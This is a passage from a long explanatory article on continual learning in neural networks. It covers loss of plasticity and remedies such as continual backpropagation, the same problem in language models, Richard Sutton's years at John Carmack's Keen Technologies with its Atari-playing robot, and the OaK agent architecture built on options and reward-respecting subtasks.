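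The utility score is a rule of thumb. The formula gives a high score to a unit that always outputs 5, though the unit carries no information and a constant could replace it. The score in the 2023 version subtracted each unit's average output, so such a unit would score zero. It also gave higher scores to units with small incoming weights because they can change faster. Dohare and colleagues found at the time that every part of the longer formula helped, but the *Nature* study uses the shorter one.

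### How well it worked

In the ImageNet sequence, continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th task than on the first. Its final accuracy was only slightly above that of a freshly initialised network, so by that measure starting again for each task would work almost as well. But continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the pictures, compared with about 125 for the fresh network, evidently because features learned on earlier tasks were still useful.

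It also eliminated the loss in the CIFAR-100 test, where its accuracy on all 100 categories was 76.13%. For the walking robot, the group combined it with L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. The robot then kept adapting with little or no loss, and with constant friction it was still improving after 50 million steps. Without the penalty, the results depended too much on the exact settings.

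According to the study's abstract, gradient descent is not enough, and lasting learning needs a random component. The ImageNet results don't support that on their own, because L2 regularization has no random component and the network using it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The evidence for randomness comes from the other problems. With the rearranged digits, L2 regularization slowed the loss of learning ability but didn't stop it. With the walking robot, it worked only at a strength that left the robot stuck with a mediocre walk.

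### Lost plasticity and forgetting

None of the main tests measured whether continual backpropagation prevents catastrophic forgetting. The ImageNet tasks almost never repeat, so forgetting an old one doesn't hurt performance. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network still had all its old pictures to train on. With constant friction, an agent trained with ordinary PPO forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn it. The group designed continual backpropagation to address the inability to relearn, and Dohare and colleagues state that it "does not tackle the forgetting problem".

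Continual backpropagation could even make forgetting worse. Its utility score mostly reflects recent examples. With $\eta$ at 0.99, an example from 500 updates ago has less than 1% of the weight of the newest one. If a warehouse robot spends a month in the main hall, the units it needs for the cold store will have very low scores and will be replaced first. The group suggests a longer-term utility score as one possible fix. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but the cure he describes also needs a separate step size for every weight.

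A network can be good at learning new things but bad at retaining old ones, or the reverse. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) measured both abilities in the parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. In one test, the model memorised some data and then had to learn a search procedure. The researchers checked how well it learned the procedure and how much of the data it still remembered. How easily a part learned and how well it preserved old abilities depended on different aspects of its role.

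In robot simulations, forgetting may be a bigger obstacle than loss of plasticity. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added continual backpropagation to another reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, and generally saw no improvement. It suggests that the agents lacked stability, not plasticity. But TD3 replays a large store of past experience, and the Alberta group had already pointed out that a large store can hide the effect of new data. The result therefore provides little evidence about streaming agents.

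### Other remedies

The group tried several existing techniques on the rearranged digits.

| Technique | What it does | Result over 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Pulls all weights towards zero | Less loss, but units kept dying |
| Shrink and Perturb | Does the same and adds random noise to all weights | Almost no loss, if the amount of noise was right |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | More loss than with plain backpropagation |
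| Online normalization | Rescales the outputs of each layer | Better at first, worse later |
| Adam | Adjusts each weight's changes to its recent gradients | Severe loss, with about 60% of units dead |
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces the least useful units | No loss |

Dropout, normalization and Adam are standard tools because they work well when training happens once. Here they made things worse.

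ReDo, a 2023 method that also resets inactive units, is probably the closest rival. In the robot test, it did much better than standard PPO but worse than L2 regularization alone. The group was testing a competitor to its own algorithm, and it calls the comparison preliminary.

Resetting the whole network from time to time also restores plasticity. This is practical for an agent with a large store of experience to retrain on, but a streaming agent would lose everything it knew. Later work has moved towards smaller resets. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Hernandez-Garcia and others that scores and resets individual weights, so a unit with one useless connection can keep the rest. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) instead controls the size of the weights directly by scaling them back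 down.

### Whether the change has to be abrupt

Most of these experiments switch tasks suddenly, but the real world often changes gradually. Liu and Mou tested how much this matters in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). They gave digit pictures random labels and changed the labels for each new task. With sudden changes, an ordinary network fell from 100% accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, its accuracy stayed near 100%. They argue that after a small change the best weights are still close to the current ones, so gradient descent can reach them.

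Tests with abrupt changes therefore probably exaggerate loss of plasticity, but gradual change doesn't always prevent it. The *Nature* study includes a task in which only one bit of the input pattern flips at a time, with long pauses between flips. The network's error still rose with all six kinds of unit the researchers tried, in some cases to the level of a linear learner. The network had only five hidden units, though, and small networks lose plasticity sooner.

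Liu and Mou also tested remedies on a small text model with a single transformer block. Shrink and Perturb worked, while ReDo and L2 regularization did poorly. ReDo may suit transformers badly because their units respond smoothly and seldom go completely dead. Continual backpropagation, which Liu and Mou didn't test, could have the same weakness because it also replaces whole units.

### Language models

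Long training can also harm a language model, even though developers usually train it only once, on shuffled text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies saved at different points in pre-training. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) ended up 2–3% worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, though it was better before fine-tuning. They didn't see this in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

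This may not be the same problem. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models, it did more damage to the models that had been trained longer. Part of what they found is therefore that changing the weights damages old abilities, which is closer to forgetting than to losing the ability to learn.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), from the San Francisco AI company Zyphra, reports a more direct test. Hernandez-Garcia had also worked on the *Nature* study. The team trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and then discarded it, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

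At first, experience with other languages helped. The largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, by their measure. But eventually every model began to get worse. The smallest ones declined from the first round on, and the one with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The turning point fitted a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts. Doubling the model's size makes the decline start about 1.8 times later. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters. Both figures are consistent with what Springer and colleagues saw.

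The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages throughout, so sudden changes of task aren't necessary for the loss. In one model, though, the decline came later without them.

If the formula held for a trillion parameters, the size Oak Lab wants, the decline would start after roughly 540 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and it depends on whether plasticity declines with the amount of data or the number of weight updates. These models made one update per half million tokens, so 540 trillion tokens is about a billion updates. A robot that updated its weights 25 times a second would make that many in about 16 months.

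The cause of the decline is less clear in language models than in the Alberta group's networks. Weights tended to grow and units tended to become nearly inactive, including over 95% of the units in a single layer of one model. But the 106-million-parameter model got worse during a long period when its average weight was shrinking, and the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after the number of inactive units had stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single measure that tracked the decline in every model.

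Keeping weights small does seem to help a network keep learning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and varied the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. For a billion-parameter model with a long training run, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest error after pre-training, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The model with the lowest pre-training error may therefore not be the one that learns best afterwards.

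These models still had a training phase followed by limited fine-tuning, so they weren't learning at every moment of use. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as one way to deal with inactive units in transformers, but they didn't test it on their models.

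## Sutton at John Carmack's Keen Technologies, 2023 to 2026

Sutton joined Keen Technologies, John Carmack's small Dallas company, while his Alberta group was finishing the *Nature* study, and he stayed for almost three years. Carmack wanted AI to learn from experience. Keen's public work from that time, which includes a robot that learns Atari games in real time, shows how much the two men agreed on methods.

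### How Carmack came to AI

John Carmack is best known as the lead programmer of the games Doom and Quake. He also built rockets for a decade and led the technical work on virtual reality headsets at Oculus, which Meta (then Facebook) bought in 2014. While he was at Meta, the founders of OpenAI tried to recruit him, which surprised him because he wasn't an AI specialist. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), written for a conference talk in Edmonton, Carmack recalls that he then read up on the field, going through Sutton's textbook twice, and decided AI was the most important thing he could work on.

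Carmack founded Keen in 2022 and announced $20 million of funding that August. The investors included Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke, Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison, the chip designer Jim Keller and Sequoia Capital, the venture firm that later interviewed Sutton and Javed. In December Carmack left Meta to concentrate on Keen. Fortune (2022) described the company's goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities.

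He chose not to work on language models. He calls their achievements awe-inspiring, but thinks few people outside the field appreciate that a model can "know everything without learning anything". He wanted a system that learns from a stream of interactive experience, as animals do.

### The 2023 partnership

Carmack and Sutton announced their partnership in Edmonton on 25 September 2023. Sutton kept his professorship and his post as chief scientific adviser at Amii. According to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the two were aiming for "a genuine AI prototype by 2030".

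Carmack and Sutton described this goal a little differently in interviews for *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (Snyder, 2023). Carmack loosely expected a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by around 2030. Sutton spoke of fundamental algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by then. Carmack admitted that they had no "line of sight" to the goal. They knew a number of problems remained unsolved and had reason to think them tractable, but they couldn't yet list them.

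Keen had five people at the time. Sutton and Carmack both wanted it to look beyond the current ideas of an industry they accused of groupthink. Sutton complained that researchers were copying past successes, citing the rush to build chatbots after ChatGPT. Carmack said that AI had plenty of money, computing power and data, but that fashion might be holding back important breakthroughs.

### Why Keen settled on Atari games

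Carmack's first idea was a "video wall", an endless scroll of television and interactive content that an agent could explore, guided by its own curiosity. He thought watching video would teach the agent basic facts, for example that objects still exist when out of sight, and so make games easier to learn. He dropped the idea when he found plenty of fundamental problems to solve in simple games. He also tried games for the Sega Master System, a 1980s console, partly to be contrarian, but switched to Atari because he could compare his results with a decade of published research.

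Much of that research follows DeepMind's 2013 program, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Later agents match or beat the top reported human scores on most of the games, but the standard experiment gives them 200 million frames of experience. At 60 frames a second, that is more than a month of nonstop play. A person can learn to play in about an hour, though Carmack points out that the person isn't starting from birth.

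More recent agents learn much faster. BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), a 2023 system, does well after about two hours of play. Much of its improvement comes from periodically resetting parts of its network, which Carmack takes as a sign that something fundamental is wrong with current methods. The Alberta group's experiments also suggest this, since resets help a network that is losing its ability to learn.

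### When the game doesn't wait

In most Atari research, the game pauses until the agent has chosen an action and then carries it out immediately. Carmack thinks researchers should stop treating Atari games like turn-based board games. If the game keeps running, the agent has two separate problems.

One is speed, because an agent can act only as often as its network can compute a decision. Carmack found that older algorithms could make about 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, but some of the newer, faster-learning ones were orders of magnitude too slow.

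The other is the delay between an agent's decision and its effect. People have this problem too, with average reaction times of over 160 milliseconds. If an agent makes 15 decisions a second and each one takes 165 milliseconds to show up on the screen, it will make two more decisions before it sees any effect of the first.

This is a serious problem for an agent that learns to predict the next screen from the current screen and its latest action. If it presses left and then right, the screen may move left just after it presses right, so it learns the wrong effect for both actions. Carmack found that many of the best recent algorithms failed for this reason. Older ones, which learn values without predicting the next screen, mostly got worse gradually. Performance fell quickly in Breakout, where the player has to meet a fast ball, and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man.

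An engineer could recover much of the lost performance by giving the predictor a list of the actions that have been chosen but have not yet taken effect. But that requires knowing the delay in advance, and Carmack wanted agents to handle the delay themselves.

### The robot

To find out what else might differ in the physical world, Keen built a robot that plays Atari with a real joystick. The version Carmack showed in 2025 had a camera pointed at a screen, servo motors to move the joystick, and a gaming laptop that trained the agent as it played. The team tested it on eight games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Centipede and Battle Zone.

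Reading the score was the hardest part. The agent needs the score for its reward, but some games hide it or move it around. Carmack had several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction during the talk. The servos and joysticks also kept wearing out. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the talk, calls the robot "kind of a stunt". It reports decent learning after a few hours of experience and suggests that human-level play looked feasible, but gives no scores.

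*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in June 2026, a month before Sutton and Javed left. It describes a sturdier version that costs less than $1,000. A small computer replaces the console and runs the games on a 5-inch screen. It displays the reward as square black-and-white markers, similar to QR codes, that the camera can read reliably. One marker shows the reward as 1, 0 or −1, and another changes with every new reward so that the agent can count rewards that come close together.

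Javed designed the joystick robot. It has three servos, two for the stick and one for the fire button, and every moving part runs on ball bearings. The team replaced plastic gears with metal ones and made the movements smoother, because jerky ones were wearing out the joysticks. They also gave the robot a reflex. If a motor draws more than 1,200 milliamps, which usually means it is pushing against something, the software stops the motor where it is and cuts its power for a millisecond. After these changes the robot ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

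The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action.

### How the agent learned

The agent receives 30 camera frames a second and chooses a new action every two frames. It sends each action immediately, then updates its weights, so learning doesn't delay the action. Its input also includes a fading average of its recent actions, which gives it some information about actions whose effects haven't yet appeared on the screen.

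The training target is an extended version of the temporal-difference update. Instead of one reward and the next prediction, it uses the next twelve rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{11} r_{12} + \gamma^{12} V$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_{12}$ are the rewards over the next twelve frames, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $V$ is the value predicted after the twelfth. A slightly older copy of the network, refreshed every 32 frames, computes $V$ so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Twelve frames last 0.4 seconds and the delay is about five frames, so the target includes some rewards that the action could have affected. This probably helps the agent cope with the delay.

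Every four frames, the agent updates its weights on a batch of 16 moments. Four are the most recent, and the other twelve are replayed from a store of past experience. On average, the agent trains on each moment about four times.

Javed and colleagues ran the agent on six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They did at least four runs per game with the same settings, and each run lasted five and a half hours. The experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved on every game, and its results were consistent from run to run.

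It's hard to tell how well it played, because the results are average rewards per time step, with no human player for comparison. Because the markers show only 1, 0 or −1, a dot worth 10 points in Ms. Pac-Man presumably counts as much as a bonus worth thousands. The experiment does show that a standard deep reinforcement learning method can learn from one stream of physical experience within hours, without a simulator or human examples.

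### Changing the robot's body

The experiment most relevant to run-time learning tested whether an agent trained on one robot could play on another. After six hours of training on each game, the researchers stopped the learning and tested the agent on its own robot and on a second one of the same design with a different joystick. It did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing.

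The two robots differed only in the small ways that any two copies of a machine do, so a company that trains one robot and copies its weights to a thousand others could have the same problem. On two of the games, the researchers let the agent keep learning after the swap, and its performance improved.

This is direct evidence that changing the weights during use can help. But each agent trained on only one body, so its training didn't reward behavior that would work on others. An agent trained on twenty slightly different robots might have adjusted to a new one without changing its weights, but the study didn't test that.

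### Learning one game after another

Carmack thought the bigger problem was learning several games in sequence. Agents can learn many games in parallel, because each update then averages over all of them. If an agent masters one game, spends millions of steps on others and comes back, it starts by playing almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it did the first time, so some knowledge has survived. But people keep much of a skill for years without practice, and Carmack calls the agent's forgetting unacceptable.

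Carmack complains that an agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games still starts the next one playing "like an idiot". He cites DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on many tasks, which learned a new game more slowly than a network starting from scratch.

He proposed a benchmark to measure all of this together. His slides list the details with question marks: eight games, played in turn for 400,000 frames each, and three cycles through the whole set. Only the scores in the last cycle count, so an agent that remembers the games has an advantage over one that must relearn each in under two hours of play. The agent gets no label identifying the game, because Carmack considers such labels cheating. In his view, changing games is no different from reaching a new level.

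The agent would have to beat BBF when BBF learns each game from scratch. That would be easy for a person, who would obviously play better on the third visit to a game, but Carmack says even not getting worse is a challenge for agents.

*Physical Atari* doesn't include this test. Its agents learned each game separately, so the results don't show whether Keen made progress against forgetting between games.

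### Carmack's doubts about streaming learning

Carmack and Sutton agreed on a lot, including the goal of an agent that learns from a single stream of experience while the world carries on around it. In his slides, Carmack called training in many parallel environments "a crutch". He also questioned whether neural networks and backpropagation were the right foundation, though he found the idea of abandoning them scary. He was slightly worried that language models might one day learn unfamiliar environments well enough to replace traditional reinforcement learning. He said this would be an important bitter lesson even if they did it very inefficiently.

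Carmack mentioned "some healthy differences of opinion" with Sutton. One was over streaming learning without replay, which Sutton and Joseph Modayil, another Keen researcher, favoured. Carmack doubted that an agent trained this way could learn varied tasks over days of training. He argued that each update changes the network's output for every situation at least slightly, and that billions of these changes, even if random, will eventually destroy old knowledge.

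He cited language models as support. They train on huge shuffled batches, which he suspects is necessary for learning so many different things. He argued that a model trained on a library one book at a time would forget each book as it learned the next, even with unlimited time.

Carmack's alternative was to keep everything, since storing terabytes of observations is practical. A robot like Keen's would need less than 50 terabytes for a year of nonstop play, because its agent uses pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, which come to about 127 gigabytes a day at 30 pictures a second. Learning from all those records is harder, because the agent replays about 90 old moments a second and would need about four months to go through the year once. Carmack also acknowledged that an agent learning from old records can develop "a coherent fantasy", because it never tries out its new ideas in the real game.

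### What came out under Keen's name

At least two papers list Keen as an author's employer, and Sutton and Javed worked on both. *Physical Atari*, which appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, is clearly Keen's own, as all five of its authors were listed at Keen: Javed, Modayil, Gloria Kennickell, Sutton and Carmack. Javed and colleagues released the code and building instructions, as Carmack had promised in 2025.

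The other paper, *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025), extends SwiftTD, their earlier method for learning predictions from a stream, to choosing actions. It lists Javed at Keen, but according to a footnote he did the work at the University of Alberta, and Sutton gives only his university address. The paper is therefore better evidence of their interests than of Keen's work.

Their test problem is an artificial version of animal training. The agent receives up to 60,000 signals, each on or off, and only two of them matter. Every 50 to 70 steps, one of the two comes on, and if the agent chooses the matching one of four actions, it earns a reward four to six steps later. The other signals switch on at random, at a rate that drifts over time. The agent has to work out which signal the reward depended on, with thousands of irrelevant ones on at any moment.

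Over 300,000 steps, Swift-Sarsa earned close to the highest possible reward across a wide range of settings, though it did worse with more noise. The problem is much simpler than an Atari game, because a weighted sum of the signals is enough to solve it. Javed and Sutton suggest that with better features the algorithm might match deep reinforcement learning on Atari, but they didn't test this.

The designs of the two agents are very different:

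| | *Physical Atari* | *Swift-Sarsa* |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Learned by a deep network | Supplied in advance |
| Past experience | Stored and replayed | Used as it arrives, then discarded |
| Step sizes | Mostly set by AdamW, a version of the standard Adam optimizer | Learned separately for each weight |
| Task | Six games seen through a camera | Finding two useful signals among thousands |

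The first and second columns don't cleanly separate Carmack's approach from Sutton's, because Sutton is an author of both papers. The robot reserves part of each batch for its newest experience, a method from a paper Sutton co-wrote in 2017. The robot study was meant to show that existing algorithms could learn reliably on the hardware, so a familiar method made sense. Still, the only agent Keen has described in full relied on replay, and Carmack reported that the Adam optimizer was surprisingly hard to beat after his colleague Lucas Nestler had tried a dozen newer alternatives.

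### Keen after Sutton

When Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026, he praised Carmack and Keen and wrote that he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path", according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). In the post that BetaKit quotes, he begins with "Like Keen" and stresses the two companies' shared belief in reinforcement learning and run-time experience. He doesn't mention replay or any dispute with Carmack as a reason for leaving, and there are no reports of a quarrel.

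Neither outlet quotes a response from Carmack, and later news coverage doesn't appear to include one, though he may have commented on social media. Two of the six researchers Keen listed in 2025 have left, including the designer of its robot. Keen hasn't said publicly whether it has replaced them or whether it still expects a prototype by 2030.

Keen is a private company, and the $20 million from 2022 is the only funding it has announced in any detail. Its spending, remaining money and current staff numbers aren't public. It also hasn't published any results for an agent that learns several games in sequence, a problem Carmack considered very important in 2025.

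## The OaK architecture, 2025

While working at Keen, Sutton combined the later steps of the Alberta Plan into a single agent design. He presented it in August 2025 at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, held that year at the University of Alberta, and again in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. OaK stands for Options and Knowledge. An option is an extended way of behaving, such as driving to the charger, and the knowledge is the agent's predictions of where each option will lead.

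The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Sutton gave a workshop talk called *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning* (the F stood for features). He argued that an agent which learns all its life should set itself new problems as well as solve the ones it starts with. Researchers had developed plenty of ways to describe such problems, he said, but "precious little" that found them.

### Goals and special features

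Sutton has three design goals for OaK. The agent should be domain-general, meaning its designers build in no knowledge of any particular world, not even that space has three dimensions. It should be experiential, so that it learns from experience at run time, not in a special training phase. It should be open-ended, so that only computing power limits how sophisticated its ideas become. The agent's goal comes entirely from reward. Sutton accepts the reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal.

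In his talk, he built up to OaK through three simpler agents. The first learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a value function, and it can observe the full state of the world. The second can't observe the full state, so it computes its own features to describe its situation. The third also learns a transition model and plans with it. OaK adds problems that the agent sets for itself, each about reaching one of its features.

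Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) and NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* list the same three special features. Every component learns continually. Every weight has its own step size, which the agent learns by testing its earlier updates against each new moment of experience. And the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a five-step cycle. Continual backpropagation and Sutton's older work on step sizes relate to the first two features, but the cycle makes OaK a different kind of agent.

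Sutton expects the result to be simple. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he imagined a core architecture of "something like five pages of code" (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

### Options and their models

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options as an extension of the usual notion of an action. In the form OaK uses, an option is a pair:

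$$o = (\pi, \beta)$$

The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\beta$ gives the probability that the option stops in that state. The original definition also included the set of states in which the option could start, but Sutton now leaves this set out. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

An option's model predicts what will happen if the agent follows it until it stops. It has two parts:

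$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}R_K]$$

$$n(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\,[\gamma^{K}\, x(S_K)]$$

The option starts in state $s$ and stops after $K$ steps, where $K$ can vary each time. $R_1$ to $R_K$ are the rewards along the way, $\gamma$ is the discount, $x(S_K)$ is the list of features in the state where the option stops, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes. The first part is the expected reward until stopping, and the second is the expected final state, discounted by the time taken to reach it.

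Suppose the warehouse robot has an option for driving to its charger. The drive takes three steps, each step has a reward of −0.1 for the energy used, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward part is −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 = −0.271. The robot reaches the charger 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in a blocked corridor. Multiplying each probability by 0.9³, or 0.729, gives the state part, which is 0.583 for the feature "at the charger" and 0.146 for "in the corridor". If the charger has a value of 10 and the corridor 5, the value of starting the option is −0.271 + 5.83 + 0.73, or about 6.3.

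A robot can't actually be 58% at a charger, but if the value function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features, the value of this average state equals the average value of the possible states. The planner therefore loses nothing by using the average. It could lose something with a more complicated value function, so Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest keeping the value function linear and letting the agent add better features to it.

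### The cycle from a feature to a plan

MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that hosted the May lecture, describes the five steps in its announcement roughly like this:

1. Create a new feature.
2. Pose a subproblem, also called a subtask, of reaching that feature.
3. Learn an option that solves it.
4. Learn a transition model of the option.
5. Plan with the model.

Sutton and his colleagues at DeepMind's Edmonton office had demonstrated steps two to five in their 2022 study. Their first test world was a grid of 72 cells in two rooms joined by a single doorway. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in the other. Each step in a patch of cells between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1, so the best route goes around the patch, reaching the doorway in 12 steps and the goal in another 6. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99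 per step.

They skipped the first step by giving the agent a ready-made feature for each cell that is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise.

#### Posing the subtask

In the second step, the agent turns a feature into a goal. Most earlier methods had the agent reach some state as fast as possible, or maximize a signal other than the reward. In the two-room grid, an agent whose only goal was to reach the doorway quickly would walk straight through the patch that reduces its reward.

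A reward-respecting subtask keeps the original reward and adds a bonus. If the agent stops in state $s$ while pursuing feature $i$, it receives this stopping value on top of the rewards it collected on the way:

$$z_i(s) = V(s) + (\bar{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the ordinary estimated value of the state, and $x_i(s)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in that state. The feature's current weight in the value function is $w_i$, and $\bar{w}_i$ is one of the highest weights it has had. The agent therefore practises reaching the feature as if it were as valuable now as it sometimes is.

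For example, when the warehouse robot's battery is full, being at the charger adds nothing to the robot's expected reward, so the weight might be 0. When the battery is nearly empty, the weight might be 8. Setting $\bar{w}_i$ to 8 lets the robot learn a good route to the charger before it needs one. If a feature's weight never changes, there is no bonus and no point in a subtask, because ordinary planning can learn that value once.

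In the grid, Sutton and colleagues set the doorway's bonus weight to 1. Going around the patch then gives a return of 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. Any route that crosses even one penalty cell has a negative return, because it loses 1 before collecting a bonus worth slightly less than 1. Each step of delay reduces the bonus by about 1%, so with a bonus weight of 100, a one-step delay loses almost as much as a step through the patch. At that setting, the agent learned to take the shortcut through the patch.

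According to The Tech, Sutton illustrated this step at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. He narrated the baby's subproblems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again, and said nobody could have built them all in.

#### Learning the option and its model

The agent learned its option while wandering at random. This is off-policy learning, in which the agent follows one policy while learning about another. It gives more weight to the actions the second policy would be likely to choose. One stream of experience can train many options at once this way, so the warehouse robot could learn about the charger, the loading bay and the cold store while making its usual deliveries.

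The learned option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. As a result, the agent behaves sensibly in the second room, going back for the bonus when it is near the doorway and heading to the goal when it is close to the goal.

Temporal-difference learning can also produce the model, because both parts of the model are predictions that the agent can correct at every step. In a world with only 72 places, the agent wandered for 50,000 steps, and its model was good enough for nearly perfect planning after about 20,000. A robot making 15 decisions a second would need about 22 minutes to take 20,000 steps.

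#### Planning with a jump

Planning improves the value function without any new experience. For a state $s$, the agent looks up the prediction for every available action and option and keeps the best result:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o}\,[\,r(s,o) + V(n(s,o))\,]$$

Suppose all values start at zero, the models are accurate, and the planner updates all 72 cells together in repeated sweeps. If the planner uses only single steps, the first sweep gives the cells next to the goal a value of 1. The second gives their neighbours 0.99, and each later sweep reaches one cell further. The start is 18 steps away, so it gets its correct value of 0.99¹⁷, or 0.843, in the 18th sweep.

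Adding the doorway option saves the planner eleven sweeps. After six sweeps, the doorway has its correct value of 0.99⁵, or 0.951. In the seventh, the planner considers the option from the start state. The option takes 12 steps and collects no reward on the way, so the start state's value is 0 + 0.99¹² × 0.951 = 0.843.

| | Single steps only | Single steps and the option |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps until the start has its correct value | 18 | 7 |
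| Predictions to look up per cell | 4 | 5 |
| Total look-ups | 5,184 | 2,520 |

The fifth look-up is also why a bad option slows planning. An option that leads through the penalty patch is useless at the start, but the planner still has to consider it every time. If the option never helped anywhere, the total would rise to 6,480 look-ups. Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern when they updated the cells in random order with learned models. The reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while the shortcut option made it slower than with no option.

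All of this assumes that the model stays accurate while the values keep changing. If the values stopped changing, there would be little left to plan. In chess, for example, the rules never change, but no player finishes working out what every position is worth.

In OaK, the results of planning then feed back into the first step. Features that help with planning and problem solving are used to build more abstract ones, which lead to new subtasks, options and models. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* calls this a self-reinforcing loop. The 2022 experiments did not include this feedback and ran the other steps one after another, whereas an OaK agent has to run all the steps at the same time.

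### A comparison in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues also compared four ways of making options in a larger grid, with four rooms, four doorways and moves that went in the wrong direction a third of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options for the four doorways. Shortest-path options to the same doorways were second, and eigenoptions, which follow the overall layout of the world and ignore the reward, were third. Planning was slowest with the option-critic, which adjusts options to increase the main reward directly. It had learned to reach the goal well, but its options were poor in parts of the grid it seldom visited, and the planner used those parts too.

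Planning with only single steps started slowly but finished slightly ahead of everything else. The researchers doubt that this lead means much, because they measured progress by the planner's own estimate of the start cell's value. The result does show that the options made planning faster without improving the final plan.

The researchers had also chosen the doorways as goals for the agent. Doorways are obvious goals if you can see the whole map, but the agent couldn't see it.

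### What Sutton considers done

In the 2025 talk, Sutton listed eight things that an OaK agent does in parallel:

1. Learn a policy and value function for the main reward.
2. Make new features from existing ones.
3. Rank the features.
4. Pose a subproblem for each highly ranked feature.
5. Learn an option for each subproblem.
6. Learn transition models of the options and actions.
7. Plan with the models.
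8. Keep records of how useful everything is, and use them to decide what to keep.

He rated his progress on these in four ways. Some work "seems done". Some would be done if researchers had continual deep learning and could make networks learn how to learn. For some there are lots of ideas but no specific proposal, and some seems easy but has to wait for the rest.

Sutton's published work already includes a method for turning a feature into a subproblem, called reward-respecting subtasks. Values, options and models can all be learned as ordinary prediction and control problems, so a deep network could handle them if it could keep learning for as long as the agent runs. Making new features appears to be a bigger gap. At MIT nine months later, Sutton again named it as an unsolved problem, along with continual learning. He called the lack of reliable continual learning "the principal reason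 why I can't show you large scale examples" of OaK.

### Where good features come from

A poor feature makes every later step worse. If the warehouse robot has a feature for the brightness of its camera image, it could end up with an option for staring at a lamp, a model of what happens when it does, and plans that consider doing it. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that aiming at features reduces the problem of finding options to deciding which features to maximize. They considered this the most novel and least proven of their ideas.

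The reward-respecting bonus filters out some bad features. If brightness never contributes to reward, its weight stays near zero, and so does its bonus. But when reward is rare, the rule can filter out every feature. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game used to test exploration, the player has to climb, jump and collect a key before earning any points. Until the agent scores, it has no basis for giving any feature a positive weight, so the rule gives it nothing to aim for. This problem didn't arise in the grids because the researchers set the bonus weight by hand before the agent learned any values for the main task.

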